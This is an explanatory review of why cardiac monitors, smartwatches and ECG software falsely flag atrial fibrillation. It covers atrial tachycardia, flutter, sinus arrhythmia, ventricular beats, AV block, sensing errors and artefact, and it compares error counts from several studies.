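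If the atrioventricular node conducts every beat of an atrial tachycardia (AT), the pulse is fast but regular, and a detector that looks for irregularity should not flag it. Short runs are an exception because the intervals vary widely and change suddenly when a recording keeps switching between normal rhythm, with beats 800 milliseconds apart, and AT, with beats 400 milliseconds apart. Some forms of AT also speed up over the first few beats and slow down before they stop, which adds variation.

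The other cause of irregularity is variable conduction. If the atria fire every 300 milliseconds and the node conducts every second activation, the RR interval is 600 milliseconds. If it conducts every third, the interval is 900. A heart that switches unpredictably between the two might produce intervals of 600, 900, 600, 600 and 900 milliseconds. The node can also conduct each successive beat a little more slowly until it drops one, and then the intervals are not exact multiples of 300 milliseconds.

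The P waves come at regular intervals throughout. A reader can measure the gap between two visible P waves, then move along the trace in steps of that length and check for a bump at each point, even inside a T wave. If the atrial waves are evenly spaced and identical but the QRS complexes are not, the rhythm is not AF.

This method fails when too many P waves are hidden. In hospital, a doctor can inject adenosine, a drug that briefly blocks the atrioventricular node, so that the atrial waves appear without QRS complexes on top of them. A clinician reviewing a stored recording cannot do this. *Assessing Tachydysrhythmia When P-waves Are Present*, a 2026 case report, describes a 69-year-old woman with a very regular fast rhythm and visible P waves. Her doctors identified it as AT only after giving her adenosine.

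AT can also resemble normal rhythm, because its P waves look almost normal when it starts close to the sinus node. Rajpurkar, Hannun and colleagues (2017), in *Cardiologist-Level Arrhythmia Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a neural network on recordings from a single-lead patch. One of its most common mistakes was to confuse normal rhythm with ectopic atrial rhythm, which also starts outside the sinus node. The two rhythms differ mainly in the shape of the P wave, which is hard to judge when the wave is small or the trace is noisy.

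### Multifocal atrial tachycardia

Multifocal AT is probably the easiest of these rhythms to mistake for AF. Several spots in the atria fire at random, so the RR intervals have no pattern and measures of timing do little to distinguish it from AF. The delay between the P wave and QRS complex also varies. A detector that searches for a consistent P wave, as the Confirm Rx does, may not find one.

The reason the P waves vary is not fully settled. The review *Progress of Pathogenesis in Pediatric Multifocal Atrial Tachycardia* describes two explanations. Several spots may be overactive, or a single spot in the pulmonary veins may send activation into the atria by different routes.

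A diagnosis of multifocal atrial tachycardia requires at least three different P-wave shapes in the same lead, because even a normal P wave looks different from one lead to another. The baseline between the waves is flat, whereas in AF it ripples continuously. The atrial rate must also exceed 100 a minute. At lower rates, the Brazilian *III SBC Guidelines on the Analysis and Issuance of Electrocardiographic Reports* calls it multifocal atrial rhythm.

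These criteria are hard to apply to a noisy single-lead trace, where slight interference can make two P-wave shapes look like three. Frequent PACs from several sites can also meet the three-shape criterion. To tell the two apart, the reader looks for a dominant normal rhythm between the early beats, a feature that multifocal AT lacks.

The patient's history can help identify multifocal AT, which Hoevelmann and colleagues describe as a rare condition of people who have advanced lung disease or take theophylline, an airway drug. Harvey (2023), in *Challenges in diagnosing and managing multifocal atrial tachycardia*, reports a typical patient, a 69-year-old woman admitted to hospital when her chronic lung disease worsened. A reviewer who sees only the trace would not have this history.

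### Atrial flutter

In flutter, activation travels round a large circuit, re-exciting the same tissue on every lap. In the typical form, the circuit runs round the tricuspid valve, which separates the right atrium from the right ventricle. Other forms follow different routes, such as round a scar. Because each lap follows the same path, the ECG shows a continuous series of identical waves, which look like saw teeth in some leads.

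At an atrial rate of 300 a minute, each lap of the flutter circuit takes 200 milliseconds. The atrioventricular node normally blocks most of these atrial activations. If it conducts every second one, the ventricles beat at 150 a minute, and if it conducts every fourth, they beat at 75. Both rhythms are regular, so a detector that relies on irregularity can miss flutter. Watch software may classify flutter with steady four-to-one conduction as normal rhythm.

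Atrial flutter can trigger false AF flags when the conduction ratio varies. The RR intervals might then be 400, 800, 600, 400 and 600 milliseconds. A detector finds large changes between beats, and it may not recognise the flutter waves as consistent atrial activity because they no longer keep a fixed position before the QRS complex. A reader can look for intervals that cluster around multiples of 200 milliseconds, although variable delay in the AV node blurs the clusters. Identical, evenly spaced flutter waves are stronger evidence of flutter.

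Coarse AF, in which the ripple is unusually large, can look almost the same. Hoevelmann and colleagues describe a 54-year-old woman whose ECG was hard to classify for this reason. They decided it was AF because the atrial waves varied slightly in rate, height and shape and the RR intervals had no pattern. They had twelve leads to compare, but with only one lead, and small atrial waves partly covered by T waves, a careful reader might leave the diagnosis open.

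Movement can look like flutter too. In one ECG from the Swedish study, the software classified regular waves as flutter, but they came from movement of the patient's left leg and were absent from lead I, which uses only the arms. Lindow and colleagues found that 27 of the 80 ECGs the software labelled flutter showed neither flutter nor AF.

### Why the label "atrial tachycardia" is unstable

Joglar defines AT as a regular atrial rhythm above 100 beats a minute, with distinct P waves and a source outside the sinus node. The same guideline also calls atypical flutter "noncavotricuspid isthmus–dependent macroreentrant AT", meaning an AT that uses a large circuit outside the usual flutter route. Conversely, *Supervised Machine Learning Based Noninvasive Prediction of Atrial Flutter Mechanism* uses "focal atrial flutter" for a rhythm that spreads from a single point, which Joglar would call AT.

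Atrial rate alone cannot always distinguish AT from flutter, because AT can reach 250 a minute and flutter can be as slow as 240. Lindow and colleagues set the lower limit for flutter at 200 and also required that there be no flat baseline between the waves. A rhythm of 220 a minute could therefore be classified as flutter in their study and AT in another.

A study may report few cases of AT only because its review form had nowhere to record it. Letnes and colleagues gave reviewers a box for flutter and another for supraventricular tachycardia, but none for AT. Lindow and colleagues counted AT as supraventricular tachycardia, a group that includes fast rhythms with different mechanisms. Rajpurkar and colleagues had separate classes for AF, flutter, supraventricular tachycardia and ectopic atrial rhythm, but none for AT.

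Researchers sometimes count AT with AF. Physician's Weekly reports an Apple Watch study that grouped 187 patients with AF, flutter or AT. The watch classified 129 of them as AF, which was counted as correct. *Impact of the first-pass pulmonary vein isolation on ablation outcomes* similarly counted AF, flutter or AT lasting at least 30 seconds as recurrence after treatment. This grouping is reasonable for checking whether any abnormal atrial rhythm has returned, but it does not show how well a detector separates AF from flutter or AT.

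Paris, Bardy and colleagues (2020), in *Atrial signal clarity and rhythm specificity are critical when using artificial intelligence*, took the opposite approach, placing flutter and sustained AT with variable conduction in the non-AF group when they trained a neural network for a patch made by their company, Bardy Diagnostics. However, in the test recordings, they diagnosed AF if the P-wave shape varied for at least 30 seconds. Read literally, that definition would include multifocal AT, so the network's reported specificity of 99.9% is little evidence of how well it distinguishes multifocal AT from AF.

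Counting flutter and AT as correct detections can change a detector's apparent accuracy even if its output stays the same. Suppose that, of 100 flags, 80 show AF, eight show flutter or AT and 12 show something else. The positive predictive value is 80% if only AF counts as correct and 88% if flutter and AT also count. Some studies avoid the problem by excluding patients with these rhythms. Bacevicius and colleagues excluded people with other arrhythmias, including one person with typical flutter, so the specificity they report does not cover flutter or AT.

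Many pacemakers and defibrillators store fast atrial activity under a combined "AT/AF" label, and some monitors allow separate duration settings for AT. Joglar uses the term atrial high-rate episode for any atrial event that exceeds an implanted device's programmed rate limit. Such an episode may be AF, another atrial rhythm or electrical noise, so "AT" on a device report may mean only that the atrial channel recorded a high rate.

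*Management of patients with atrial tachycardia* (Meyer, Kahle and colleagues, 2025), a recent European Heart Rhythm Association consensus statement, does not remove the ambiguity. It covers the treatment of "regular AT", which presumably excludes multifocal AT. For reviewed flags, it would be safer to record the rhythm's name along with the atrial rate, the number of P-wave shapes, whether the baseline was flat, and how many atrial waves preceded each QRS complex. Someone else could then regroup the cases without reading every strip again.

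### How much the mistake matters

Mistaking flutter for AF usually matters less than mistaking normal rhythm for AF, because flutter can also lead to a stroke. The current US guideline, reproduced in part in Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)*, gives its strongest grade of recommendation to using the same risk profile for flutter as for AF when deciding on anticoagulants. If treatment restores normal rhythm, patients should continue the drugs for at least four weeks. The ESC's 2024 guideline also recommends anticoagulants for people with flutter who have a raised risk of clots. Many people with flutter also have AF at other times, which is another reason to follow them closely.

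The correct diagnosis still affects other treatment. Ablation is highly effective for typical flutter, according to Hoevelmann and colleagues, so doctors often try to restore normal rhythm instead of just slowing the heart rate. A patient with flutter who is wrongly labelled as having AF might miss out on ablation, or have it in the wrong place.

The same reasoning does not apply to every type of atrial tachycardia (AT). Hoevelmann and colleagues write that multifocal AT does not require anticoagulation and that doctors should treat the underlying lung disease. For ordinary AT, *Antithrombotic management in left sided- ablation and appendage device-closure procedures* advises against routine anticoagulation before ablation but allows for individual decisions. A study that groups flutter and AT together as "minor errors" may therefore understate the harm from some of its false positives.

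The harm is clearest when the patient has neither AF nor flutter. In the Swedish study, 12 such patients started anticoagulants because of the software's mistake. None had a major bleed on record, but they took on the risk of bleeding without the expected protection against stroke.

The American Heart Association's *AHA Clinical Update 2023 Guideline Diagnosis Management AFib Slide Set* lists frequent atrial ectopy, short bursts of AT and flutter under "Pre-AF", a stage in which patients have findings that make AF more likely. A false flag caused by frequent PACs may therefore identify someone who merits follow-up, even though it does not establish that they have AF.

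## Sinus arrhythmia, ventricular beats and sensing errors

A detector can flag AF while the atria are working normally. Sometimes the heartbeat is irregular because of breathing, extra beats from the ventricles or poor conduction between the chambers. At other times the heartbeat is regular but the device measures it wrongly, or the signal is too poor to measure.

### Sinus arrhythmia

The vagus nerve slows the sinus node. Breathing in suppresses the nerve's signals, so the heart speeds up, then slows again when breathing out lets them resume. This variation, called sinus arrhythmia, is healthy, and slow, deep breathing makes it larger.

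Sinus arrhythmia is more common in young and fit people because the vagus nerve has more influence on their resting heart rate. Beat-to-beat variation is often measured by the root mean square of successive differences (RMSSD), the typical change from one RR interval to the next. Van den Berg, Rijnbeek and colleagues (2018), in *Normal Values of Corrected Heart-Rate Variability in 10-Second Electrocardiograms for All Ages*, calculated RMSSD for 13,943 people without heart disease, adjusting every value to a heart rate of 60 beats per minute. Men aged 16 to 19 had a median of 70 milliseconds and an upper limit of normal (the 98th percentile) of 239, compared with 24 and 103 for men in their fifties. Training also raises RMSSD. Boroncsok, Babity and colleagues (2026), in *Modelling complex sports adaptation with electrocardiography*, found a median of 53 milliseconds in 500 elite athletes and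 36 in 100 non-athletes of similar age, without adjusting for the athletes' slower heart rates.

Old age alone does not rule out an irregular sinus rhythm. In the Dutch data, the upper limit rises again after 60 and reaches 230 milliseconds for men in their eighties, although the median keeps falling. Only 51 men were in that age group, so the figure is imprecise.

Here are two invented recordings of ten intervals each:

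| | RR intervals (milliseconds) | Mean | RMSSD | RMSSD ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus arrhythmia | 720, 860, 1060, 1220, 1080, 860, 720, 860, 1060, 1220 | 966 | 169 | 0.18 |
| AF | 520, 610, 480, 560, 660, 540, 500, 620, 510, 590 | 559 | 100 | 0.18 |

The first RMSSD is calculated from the nine changes between neighbouring intervals (140, 200, 160, −140, −220, −140, 140, 200 and 160). Their squares total 258,000 and average 28,667, and the square root of that average is 169. Adjusted to a heart rate of 60, the RMSSD is about 181, which is normal for a man in his late teens. Yet it is higher than the value for the AF recording. Some detectors divide RMSSD by the mean interval, as *Atrial Fibrillation Detection from Wrist Photoplethysmography Signals Using Smartwatches* describes, because variability depends on heart rate. Here the division gives both recordings the same value.

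Other timing rules also mistake sinus arrhythmia for AF. Five of the six changes in interval length in each breath exceed the BIOMONITOR III's 12% limit. *Validation of the modified Microlife blood pressure monitor* describes a simpler rule. The monitor discards any interval more than 25% from the mean, divides the standard deviation of the rest by the mean, and reports AF if the result is above 0.06. The sinus arrhythmia recording scores over 0.10, so the monitor would report AF.

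Measurements from racehorses show the same overlap. Buhl, Nissen and colleagues (2020), in *Implantable loop recorders can detect paroxysmal atrial fibrillation in Standardbred racehorses*, reviewed 100 flagged episodes from implanted monitors. RMSSD averaged 492 milliseconds (SD 190) in sinus arrhythmia and 682 milliseconds (SD 265) in AF. The absolute values do not apply to people. The overlap is also larger than it would be in unselected recordings, because the device had already flagged these episodes as irregular.

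As with premature atrial beats, the order of the intervals is more useful than their spread. In the invented sinus recording, the intervals lengthen for three beats and then shorten for three over 5.8 seconds, about the length of a slow breath. Calabrese and Lambert‐Lacroix (2025), in *Inspiratory and expiratory sinus arrhythmia in healthy human*, recorded 33 people at rest and found that the intervals usually changed at a roughly constant rate within each phase of the breath.

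Sinus arrhythmia can sometimes change the heart rate abruptly. Karemaker (2024), in *Case report*, describes a healthy 19-year-old student whose heart rate could fall from above 100 to below 60 beats a minute within a beat or two. The intervals between her heartbeats were about 600 milliseconds as she breathed in and 1,000 to 1,100 as she breathed out. A reader looking for gradual change might have mistaken this for another rhythm, but her P waves kept the same shape and the same distance from the QRS complex because every beat still came from the sinus node. When she held her breath, her heart rate settled at about 60 beats a minute.

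A clinician reviewing a stored alert cannot check for sinus arrhythmia by asking the patient to hold their breath, but the time of the recording may help. According to *Athlete's ECG Made Easy*, a guide for clinicians, sinus arrhythmia should disappear once exercise starts, so it is unlikely to explain an alert recorded during a run.

Checking for P waves does not always stop a detector from mistaking sinus arrhythmia for atrial fibrillation. Pürerfellner, Sanders and colleagues (2017), in *Adapting detection sensitivity based on evidence of irregular sinus arrhythmia*, give four reasons why the check fails in the Reveal LINQ: P waves that vary in height, a noisy baseline, a fast heart rate, and a long gap between the P wave and the QRS complex. They show ten hours of data from a patient with sinus arrhythmia and runs of extra beats. The check rejected one irregular two-minute stretch but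 let another through because the heart was beating faster and the baseline was noisy. Ten hours contain 300 two-minute stretches, so if all of them were irregular, a check that worked 99% of the time would still let about three through.

### Ventricular beats in repeating patterns

A premature ventricular contraction (PVC) starts in the ventricles, so no P wave triggers it and its QRS complex is usually wide. It does not normally reset the sinus node, so the next sinus impulse fires on schedule. That impulse reaches the ventricles while they are still recovering and produces no beat, but the following impulse conducts normally.

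If normal beats are 800 milliseconds apart and a PVC comes after 520, the next interval is therefore 1,080, and the two add up to 1,600, or two normal intervals. The premature atrial contraction in the earlier example reset the sinus node, so its intervals of 520 and 960 added up to only 1,480. This sum helps distinguish the two kinds of beat when QRS width is hard to judge, although some PVCs reset the node and some premature atrial contractions do not.

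In bigeminy, where every second beat is a PVC, the intervals alternate between 520 and 1,080 milliseconds. The RMSSD is 560 milliseconds, more than five times that of the invented AF recording, although the rhythm is predictable. In trigeminy, the intervals repeat in the order 800, 520 and 1,080 milliseconds.

In *Improving Automatic Smartwatch Electrocardiogram Diagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation*, Velraeds, Strik and colleagues (2023) compared AF with other rhythms, including those with premature beats, in Apple Watch ECGs from 723 hospital patients. They counted the intervals between beats that were within 15 milliseconds of each recording's median interval and divided by the heart rate. The typical result was 0.27 for normal ECGs, 0.19 with premature atrial beats, 0.15 with premature ventricular beats and 0.06 in AF. Premature beats disturb some intervals, but the others stay close to the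 same value, which seldom happens in AF. Patients with both atrial and ventricular premature beats are harder to classify. One such patient scored 0.053, within the range typical of AF, and Apple's software classified the rhythm as AF, although a plot of the intervals still showed clusters.

Many detectors are designed to filter out repeating patterns, with mixed success. Airaksinen, Siimes and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term continuous monitoring of arrhythmias in pigs with insertable cardiac monitors*, implanted the Confirm Rx in 13 pigs. Bigeminy and trigeminy often triggered AF flags even though the algorithm is meant to exclude them. The failure rate may differ in people, whose hearts beat more slowly.

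Optical sensors can also miss PVCs, which give a weak pulse because the ventricle has had little time to fill. Each missed pulse merges the 520 and 1,080 ms intervals into one of 1,600 ms. If the watch misses only some of these pulses, the two-value pattern becomes an unpredictable mixture of three values.

### Second-degree atrioventricular block

In second-degree block, the atrioventricular node conducts most sinus beats but drops some. The atria stay regular while the pulse does not.

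In Mobitz I, the more common form of second-degree atrioventricular block, conduction takes longer with each beat until one fails to get through. For example, a sinus node might fire every 800 milliseconds, with delays of 160, 240 and 280 milliseconds before the first three QRS complexes. If the fourth P wave is blocked and the fifth conducts after 160 milliseconds, the RR intervals are 880, 840 and 1,480 milliseconds. In Mobitz II, the delay stays constant before a beat drops out, giving intervals such as 800, 800 and 1,600 milliseconds.

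The stepping method described for atrial tachycardia identifies either form. A P wave falls at every 800-millisecond step, and one of these P waves has no QRS complex after it. In a blocked premature atrial beat, the P wave would come early, and in atrial tachycardia the P waves would come too fast.

Atrioventricular block is probably a minor source of false flags. In the Apple Watch study, the irregularity test ruled out most patients with it before the software looked for clusters. Reviewers should still record it because Mobitz II can progress to complete block, although Boroncsok and colleagues note that Mobitz I is a normal variant in athletes. The Norwegian form had no box for either type, so a reviewer would have had to choose "pause" or "other".

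### Waves counted twice and beats missed

Implanted monitors usually detect R waves using a threshold that changes during each heartbeat. The threshold starts high after each R wave so that the T wave stays below it, then falls until the next R wave crosses it. If the T wave is tall compared with the R wave, it may cross the threshold before the next R wave does.

The effect on a regular rhythm is easy to follow:

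1. The true R waves come at 0, 800, 1,600, 2,400 and 3,200 milliseconds.
2. The device also counts the T wave that peaks 300 milliseconds after the third beat.
3. Its list of beats is now 0, 800, 1,600, 1,900, 2,400 and 3,200.
4. The intervals it calculates are 800, 800, 300, 500 and 800.

Over nine true beats, a single error of this kind is enough to push the RMSSD above the AF recording's value of 100:

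| What the device does | Intervals it calculates (milliseconds) | RMSSD |
|---|---|---|
| Counts every beat correctly | 800 eight times | 0 |
| Counts one T wave | 800, 800, 300, 500, then 800 five times | 218 |
| Counts one P wave, 160 milliseconds before the R wave | 800, 800, 640, 160, then 800 five times | 288 |
| Misses one beat | 800, 800, 1600, then 800 four times | 462 |

A single sensing error rarely satisfies a confirmation rule, so a false AF alert usually requires repeated errors, and it is most likely when they occur at random. A device that counts every T wave measures alternating intervals of 300 and 500 milliseconds and twice the true heart rate, so it is more likely to report a fast rhythm than AF. In the pigs, the monitor stored normal rhythm as AF when it counted P and T waves only occasionally.

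Buhl and colleagues checked the device's 9,440 beat marks in the flagged horse recordings. Of the 422 false marks, 259 were on T waves, 90 on artefacts, 45 on the ripples of AF and 28 on P waves. The device also missed 177 real beats. P waves are normally too small to be counted, but they can be a bigger problem in people. In *Accuracy of atrial fibrillation detection by an insertable cardiac monitor*, 11 of the BIOMONITOR III's 23 false AF episodes occurred because the device counted P waves as beats, although a reader would use those waves to rule out AF.

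Devices miss beats when the R wave is small, and PVCs make missed beats more likely. *Programming Optimization in Implantable Cardiac Monitors to Reduce False-Positive Arrhythmia Alerts* (Guarracini, Testolina and colleagues, 2022) reports on eight patients with frequent false alerts. In four, the monitor missed low-amplitude PVCs because its sensing threshold had not yet fallen far enough to detect them. In two others, a very tall PVC set the threshold so high that the monitor missed the normal beat after it. If the threshold falls faster, the monitor detects more small beats but is also more likely to count a T wave as a beat.

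A reader can find these faults by checking the beat marks. If the trace has no marks, the reader can use the interval lengths instead. Two short intervals that add up to a normal one suggest an extra count, and an interval of exactly twice the normal length suggests a missed beat. The second sign is weaker because Mobitz II block produces the same interval, and the reader can tell the two apart only by looking for a QRS complex in the gap on the trace.

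### Noise and movement

Muscle activity adds fast, irregular voltages that can hide P waves and make a flat baseline look like the ripple of AF. Applied Clinical Trials' *Afib Detection* (2017) reproduces a 16-second strip from a 74-year-old man in which the baseline looks fibrillatory and the first eight seconds are irregular. But some QRS complexes follow a P wave at a constant interval, and the diagnosis was normal rhythm with premature atrial beats. Noise can also make AF look like normal rhythm with extra beats. *Six-lead electrocardiography compared to single-lead electrocardiography and photoplethysmography of a wrist-worn device* describes patients in AF whose single-lead traces looked this way because they had repeated artefacts where P waves would normally be.

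Exercise produces noise and small R waves at the same time. Letnes and colleagues reviewed 43 flagged episodes that athletes' implants had recorded during training, and only nine showed AF. Artefact accounted for 24 of the 34 false detections. The other ten included some with missed beats, which may have occurred because heavy breathing moved the implant or changed the signal.

In optical sensors, the type of movement matters. Sološenko, Vargova and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection*, added artefacts to simulated 25-second pulse signals and tested two detectors, one based on measures of irregularity and one a neural network that used the raw signal. These are the results with 12 seconds of artefact:

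| Artefact | Irregularity-based: sensitivity / specificity | Neural network: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% / 94% | 92% / 86% |
| Poor skin contact | 81% / 73% | 85% / 84% |
| Hand movement | 80% / 79% | 76% / 84% |
| Forearm movement | 75% / 83% | 67% / 83% |
| Sensor shifting on the skin | 63% / 87% | 40% / 83% |

Poor contact distorted the signal least but caused the most false positives in the irregularity-based detector, raising its false-positive rate from 6% to 27%. A shifting sensor distorted the signal far more, but mainly hid true AF. The signals were simulated, so the percentages may not hold for a watch in daily use, but the results suggest that how bad a trace looks is a poor guide to the risk of a false flag.

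### Three kinds of error and their remedies

These false flags come from three different failures, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

| Error | Typical causes | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The device correctly measures an irregular rhythm that is not AF | Sinus arrhythmia, extra beats, atrioventricular block | Use the order of the intervals and the P waves as well as the amount of irregularity |
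| The device wrongly measures a regular rhythm | Counted T or P waves, missed R waves | Change the sensing settings, the filter or the position of the electrodes |
| The signal is unreadable | Muscle noise, movement, poor contact | Reject the recording and make another |

Sološenko and colleagues found that discarding uncertain results removed 36–64% of the irregularity-based detector's false positives, but with 12-second artefacts it left 26–34% of signals unclassified. Software may also fail to classify traces that a person could read. In the studies pooled by *Accuracy and interpretability of smartwatch electrocardiogram for early detection of atrial fibrillation*, algorithms could not classify 17% of smartwatch ECGs, while human readers found only 3% unreadable.

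A reviewer can usually tell the three errors apart by correcting the beat marks and recalculating the intervals. If the irregularity disappears, the device mismeasured a regular rhythm. If it remains, the rhythm is irregular. If the reviewer cannot place the marks, the signal is unreadable. Buhl and colleagues corrected the intervals in their horse recordings by hand. In the 12 flagged episodes of ordinary sinus rhythm, the corrected RMSSD averaged 48 milliseconds, about a tenth of the value for sinus arrhythmia.

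Some strips contain two errors. For example, a monitor that misses a PVC may record a single interval of 1,600 milliseconds. Marking the PVC splits this into intervals of 520 and 1,080 milliseconds, but the rhythm is still irregular. Better sensing would prevent a false alert for a slow heart rate but might not prevent the AF flag, so the reviewer needs to record both the PVC and the monitor's failure to detect it. In their published results, Letnes and colleagues group T waves counted as beats, missed beats and noise under "artefact/other", so the total does not show how many false flags better beat detection could have prevented.

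## Which causes are most common, and on which devices

In most published counts, premature atrial contractions (PACs) cause more false AF flags than any other rhythm. In endurance athletes with implanted monitors, however, signal faults and miscellaneous problems cause slightly more than PACs do, and in one group of stroke patients, reviewers labelled most of the false flags "sinus rhythm". The counts vary partly because devices and patients differ, and partly because researchers chose recordings differently, allowed different answers on their forms, and counted either episodes or people.

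### The Norwegian study of implanted monitors

The most detailed count comes from Letnes and colleagues, who studied 191 patients from two trials of exercise and AF. Of these, 159 were non-athletes and 32 were endurance athletes, who ran or rowed for more than five hours a week, or cycled or cross-country skied for more than eight. All had ECG-confirmed AF and a Confirm Rx monitor implanted under the skin. The researchers collected the episodes that the monitors flagged in the four weeks before each trial began, and 3,041 had a stored trace to review.

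Five cardiologists, two cardiology residents and a hospital internist shared the review of the episodes. A second reader checked doubtful episodes without knowing the first reader's answer, and an experienced electrophysiologist settled disagreements. The reviewers found AF in 54% of all episodes, and the average PPV per patient was 53%.

Those two figures are close, but the separate figures for athletes and non-athletes differ. Pooling all episodes gives a PPV of 46% for the athletes and 56% for the non-athletes. Averaging across patients reverses the order, with 59% for the athletes and 51% for the non-athletes, although this second difference could easily be due to chance.

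The reviewers attributed the false positives to these causes:

| Finding | Athletes (280 false positives) | Non-athletes (1,115 false positives) |
|---|---|---|
| PACs | 115 (41%) | 496 (44%) |
| Artefact or other | 123 (44%) | 309 (28%) |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 33 (12%) | 43 (3.9%) |
| Premature ventricular contractions (PVCs) | 8 (2.9%) | 100 (9%) |
| Atrial flutter | 8 (2.9%) | 46 (4.1%) |
| Other supraventricular tachycardia | 0 | 4 (0.4%) |
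| Pause | 0 | 3 (0.3%) |

Reviewers could mark several findings for one episode, so the percentages need not add up to 100. The athletes' column has 287 findings for 280 episodes. The non-athletes' column has 1,001 findings for 1,115 episodes, so at least 114 false positives have no finding listed, even though the form required at least one per episode. The paper does not explain the gap. If all 114 were PACs, the PAC share among non-athletes would rise from 44% to 55%.

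The athletes' column needs more caution because most of its episodes come from seven of the 32 athletes. The researchers waived their limit of 50 episodes per patient for these seven, whose episodes an earlier study had already adjudicated. Each had at least 58 episodes, which makes more than 400 in total, and the PPV and the number of false positives imply that all 32 athletes had only about 520. A single athlete with marked sinus arrhythmia could therefore account for much of the 12%. The paper reports a P value below 0.001 for the difference in sinus arrhythmia, but a test that treats every episode as independent overstates the certainty when so many come from the same few people.

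There is still good reason to expect more sinus arrhythmia in the athletes, because they were younger (57 on average, compared with 65) and had a slower resting heart rate (49 beats a minute, compared with 61). Across the whole study, Letnes and colleagues found sinus arrhythmia in 21% of the false positives from patients under 50 and in 7% of those from the older groups. These figures cannot be simple shares of all episodes, because the table gives an overall share of 5.4%, which is lower than both. They may be averages across patients. The difference between the age groups is probably more reliable than either percentage.

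Only four of the 1,395 false positives were supraventricular tachycardia other than flutter. However, the form had no box for atrial tachycardia (AT), so a reviewer might have marked a short run of it as PACs. The patients may also have had very little AT in those four weeks.

A larger UK study of the same monitor, limited to episodes of at least six minutes, also found that extra beats were the most common cause, accounting for about half of the false positives.

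### Other patients with implanted monitors

The Norwegian patients all had AF already. Wouters, Gruwez and colleagues (2022), in *The Potential and Limitations of Mobile Health and Insertable Cardiac Monitors*, report early results from REMOTE, a Belgian trial in people who had no known AF but had suffered a stroke or mini-stroke of unexplained cause. Doctors implanted monitors in 39 of them. The devices flagged 259 possible AF episodes in 10 patients, and the hospital's remote monitoring team labelled them as follows:

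| Label after review | Episodes | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 200 | 8 |
| Ectopic (extra) beats | 40 | 3 |
| AF | 5 | 1 |
| Noise | 2 | 1 |
| Oversensing (a false beat count) | 1 | 1 |
| No label | 11 | 2 |

Sinus rhythm accounts for 200 (82%) of the 243 false positives that received a label. This looks very different from the Norwegian result, but the two teams were partly answering different questions. The label "sinus rhythm" describes what the heart was doing, but not why the device called it AF. The cause could have been sinus arrhythmia, a missed beat or a counted T wave, each of which the Norwegian team recorded separately or in a comment. Some of the 200 episodes might have been classified as "artefact or other" in Norway.

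The most common causes also depend on how a recording reaches the clinic. *Incidence of false-positive transmissions during remote rhythm monitoring with implantable loop recorders* (2020) covers 695 transmissions from 559 patients with a Reveal LINQ. A nurse and an electrophysiologist reviewed them all. In alerts sent by the device, the main causes of error were premature atrial and ventricular beats. In scheduled downloads, they were signal dropout and missed beats. The study included transmissions of every kind, and missed beats can also produce a false report of a pause, so the result for scheduled downloads may have little to do with AF. Still, a clinic that reviews only alerts could find different causes from one that also reviews scheduled downloads, even if both use the same devices.

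In that study, the share of false transmissions also varied with the reason for the implant. It was 46% in patients monitored for AF, 71% in those who had fainted and 86% in those with an unexplained stroke. AF is probably rarer in the last two groups, which lowers the PPV.

*False-positive alarms in patients with implantable loop recorder followed by remote monitoring* (2024), a systematic review of 12 reports covering 3,305 patients, found that AF was the most common type of false alarm and that premature atrial and ventricular beats were the main cause of false AF alarms. The BIOMONITOR III may be an exception, since P waves counted as heartbeats caused nearly half of its false AF episodes.

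Newer devices still produce false alerts. DAIC's *New Study Uncovers Why False Positives Persist in AI-Equipped Implantable Cardiac Monitors* (2026) describes an expert review of 2,659 episodes from four manufacturers' monitors, covering all arrhythmias, not only AF. On devices with the manufacturer's own AI, 32.9% of episodes needed no action, compared with 45.4% on devices without it. However, the experts could not classify 30.6% of the episodes from the AI-equipped devices and 20.1% from the others, so the share of useful episodes was almost the same, at about 36% and 34%. Implicity, which presented the research, sells software to filter these alerts, so it has an interest in showing that the manufacturers' filters fall short.

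### Software that reads 12-lead ECGs

The Swedish study gives the clearest count by patient because Lindow and colleagues used only each patient's first ECG. The patients averaged 78 years old and had their ECGs in primary care. Three experienced readers agreed on the true rhythm whenever the software had wrongly reported AF or flutter.

| True rhythm | Wrongly reported as AF (62 patients) | Wrongly reported as flutter (27 patients) |
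|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm with PACs | 33 (53%) | 2 (7%) |
| Sinus rhythm with PVCs | 6 (10%) | 1 (4%) |
| Second-degree atrioventricular block | 6 (10%) | 0 |
| Sinus arrhythmia | 5 (8%) | 1 (4%) |
| Atrial pacing with PACs | 3 (5%) | 1 (4%) |
| Sinus rhythm with no other finding | 2 (3%) | 12 (44%) |
| Sustained supraventricular tachycardia, including AT | 2 (3%) | 9 (33%) |
| Other | 5 (8%) | 1 (4%) |

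PACs were present in 37 of the 62 false AF reports (60%), including those of three paced patients and one patient listed under "other" who had both PACs and PVCs. Supraventricular tachycardia caused only two of the 62 AF errors but a third of the flutter errors. A fast, regular atrial rhythm looks more like flutter than AF, so a tool that reports the two separately will count many of its AT errors as false flutter reports. If a study combined AF and flutter reports, supraventricular tachycardia would account for 11 of 89 errors (12%).

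Second-degree block caused as many false AF reports as PVCs did. That is more than the Apple Watch results in the previous section would suggest, although six patients are too few for a firm estimate. The patients' old age may have contributed, because conduction problems become more common with age.

The Swedish table has no row for artefact. Lindow and colleagues recorded signal quality separately from the heart's rhythm, and found at least minor disturbance in 36 of the 89 misread ECGs. A reviewer in Norway might have marked some of these as artefact. The share attributed to artefact therefore differs between the two countries partly because the reviewers used different forms.

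### Watches and the missing ECG

Optical watch alerts are harder to attribute to a cause because the watch records no ECG when it detects the irregular pulse. In *Arrhythmias Other Than Atrial Fibrillation in Those With an Irregular Pulse Detected*, Perino, Gummidipundi and colleagues (2021) studied 450 Apple Heart Study participants who wore an ECG patch after receiving a notification. The patch showed no AF in 297 of them.

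Of those 297, 119 (40%) had another arrhythmia. PACs were again the most common, making up 1% to 15% of all heartbeats in about a quarter of the 297. PVCs were that frequent in 9%, and 5% had a run of AT lasting at least 30 beats. About 10% had a short run of ventricular tachycardia. The researchers did not count runs of supraventricular tachycardia shorter than 30 beats, or pauses under three seconds.

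These figures do not show what caused the false alerts, because participants wore the patch about two weeks after the alert, according to Stanford Medicine (2019).

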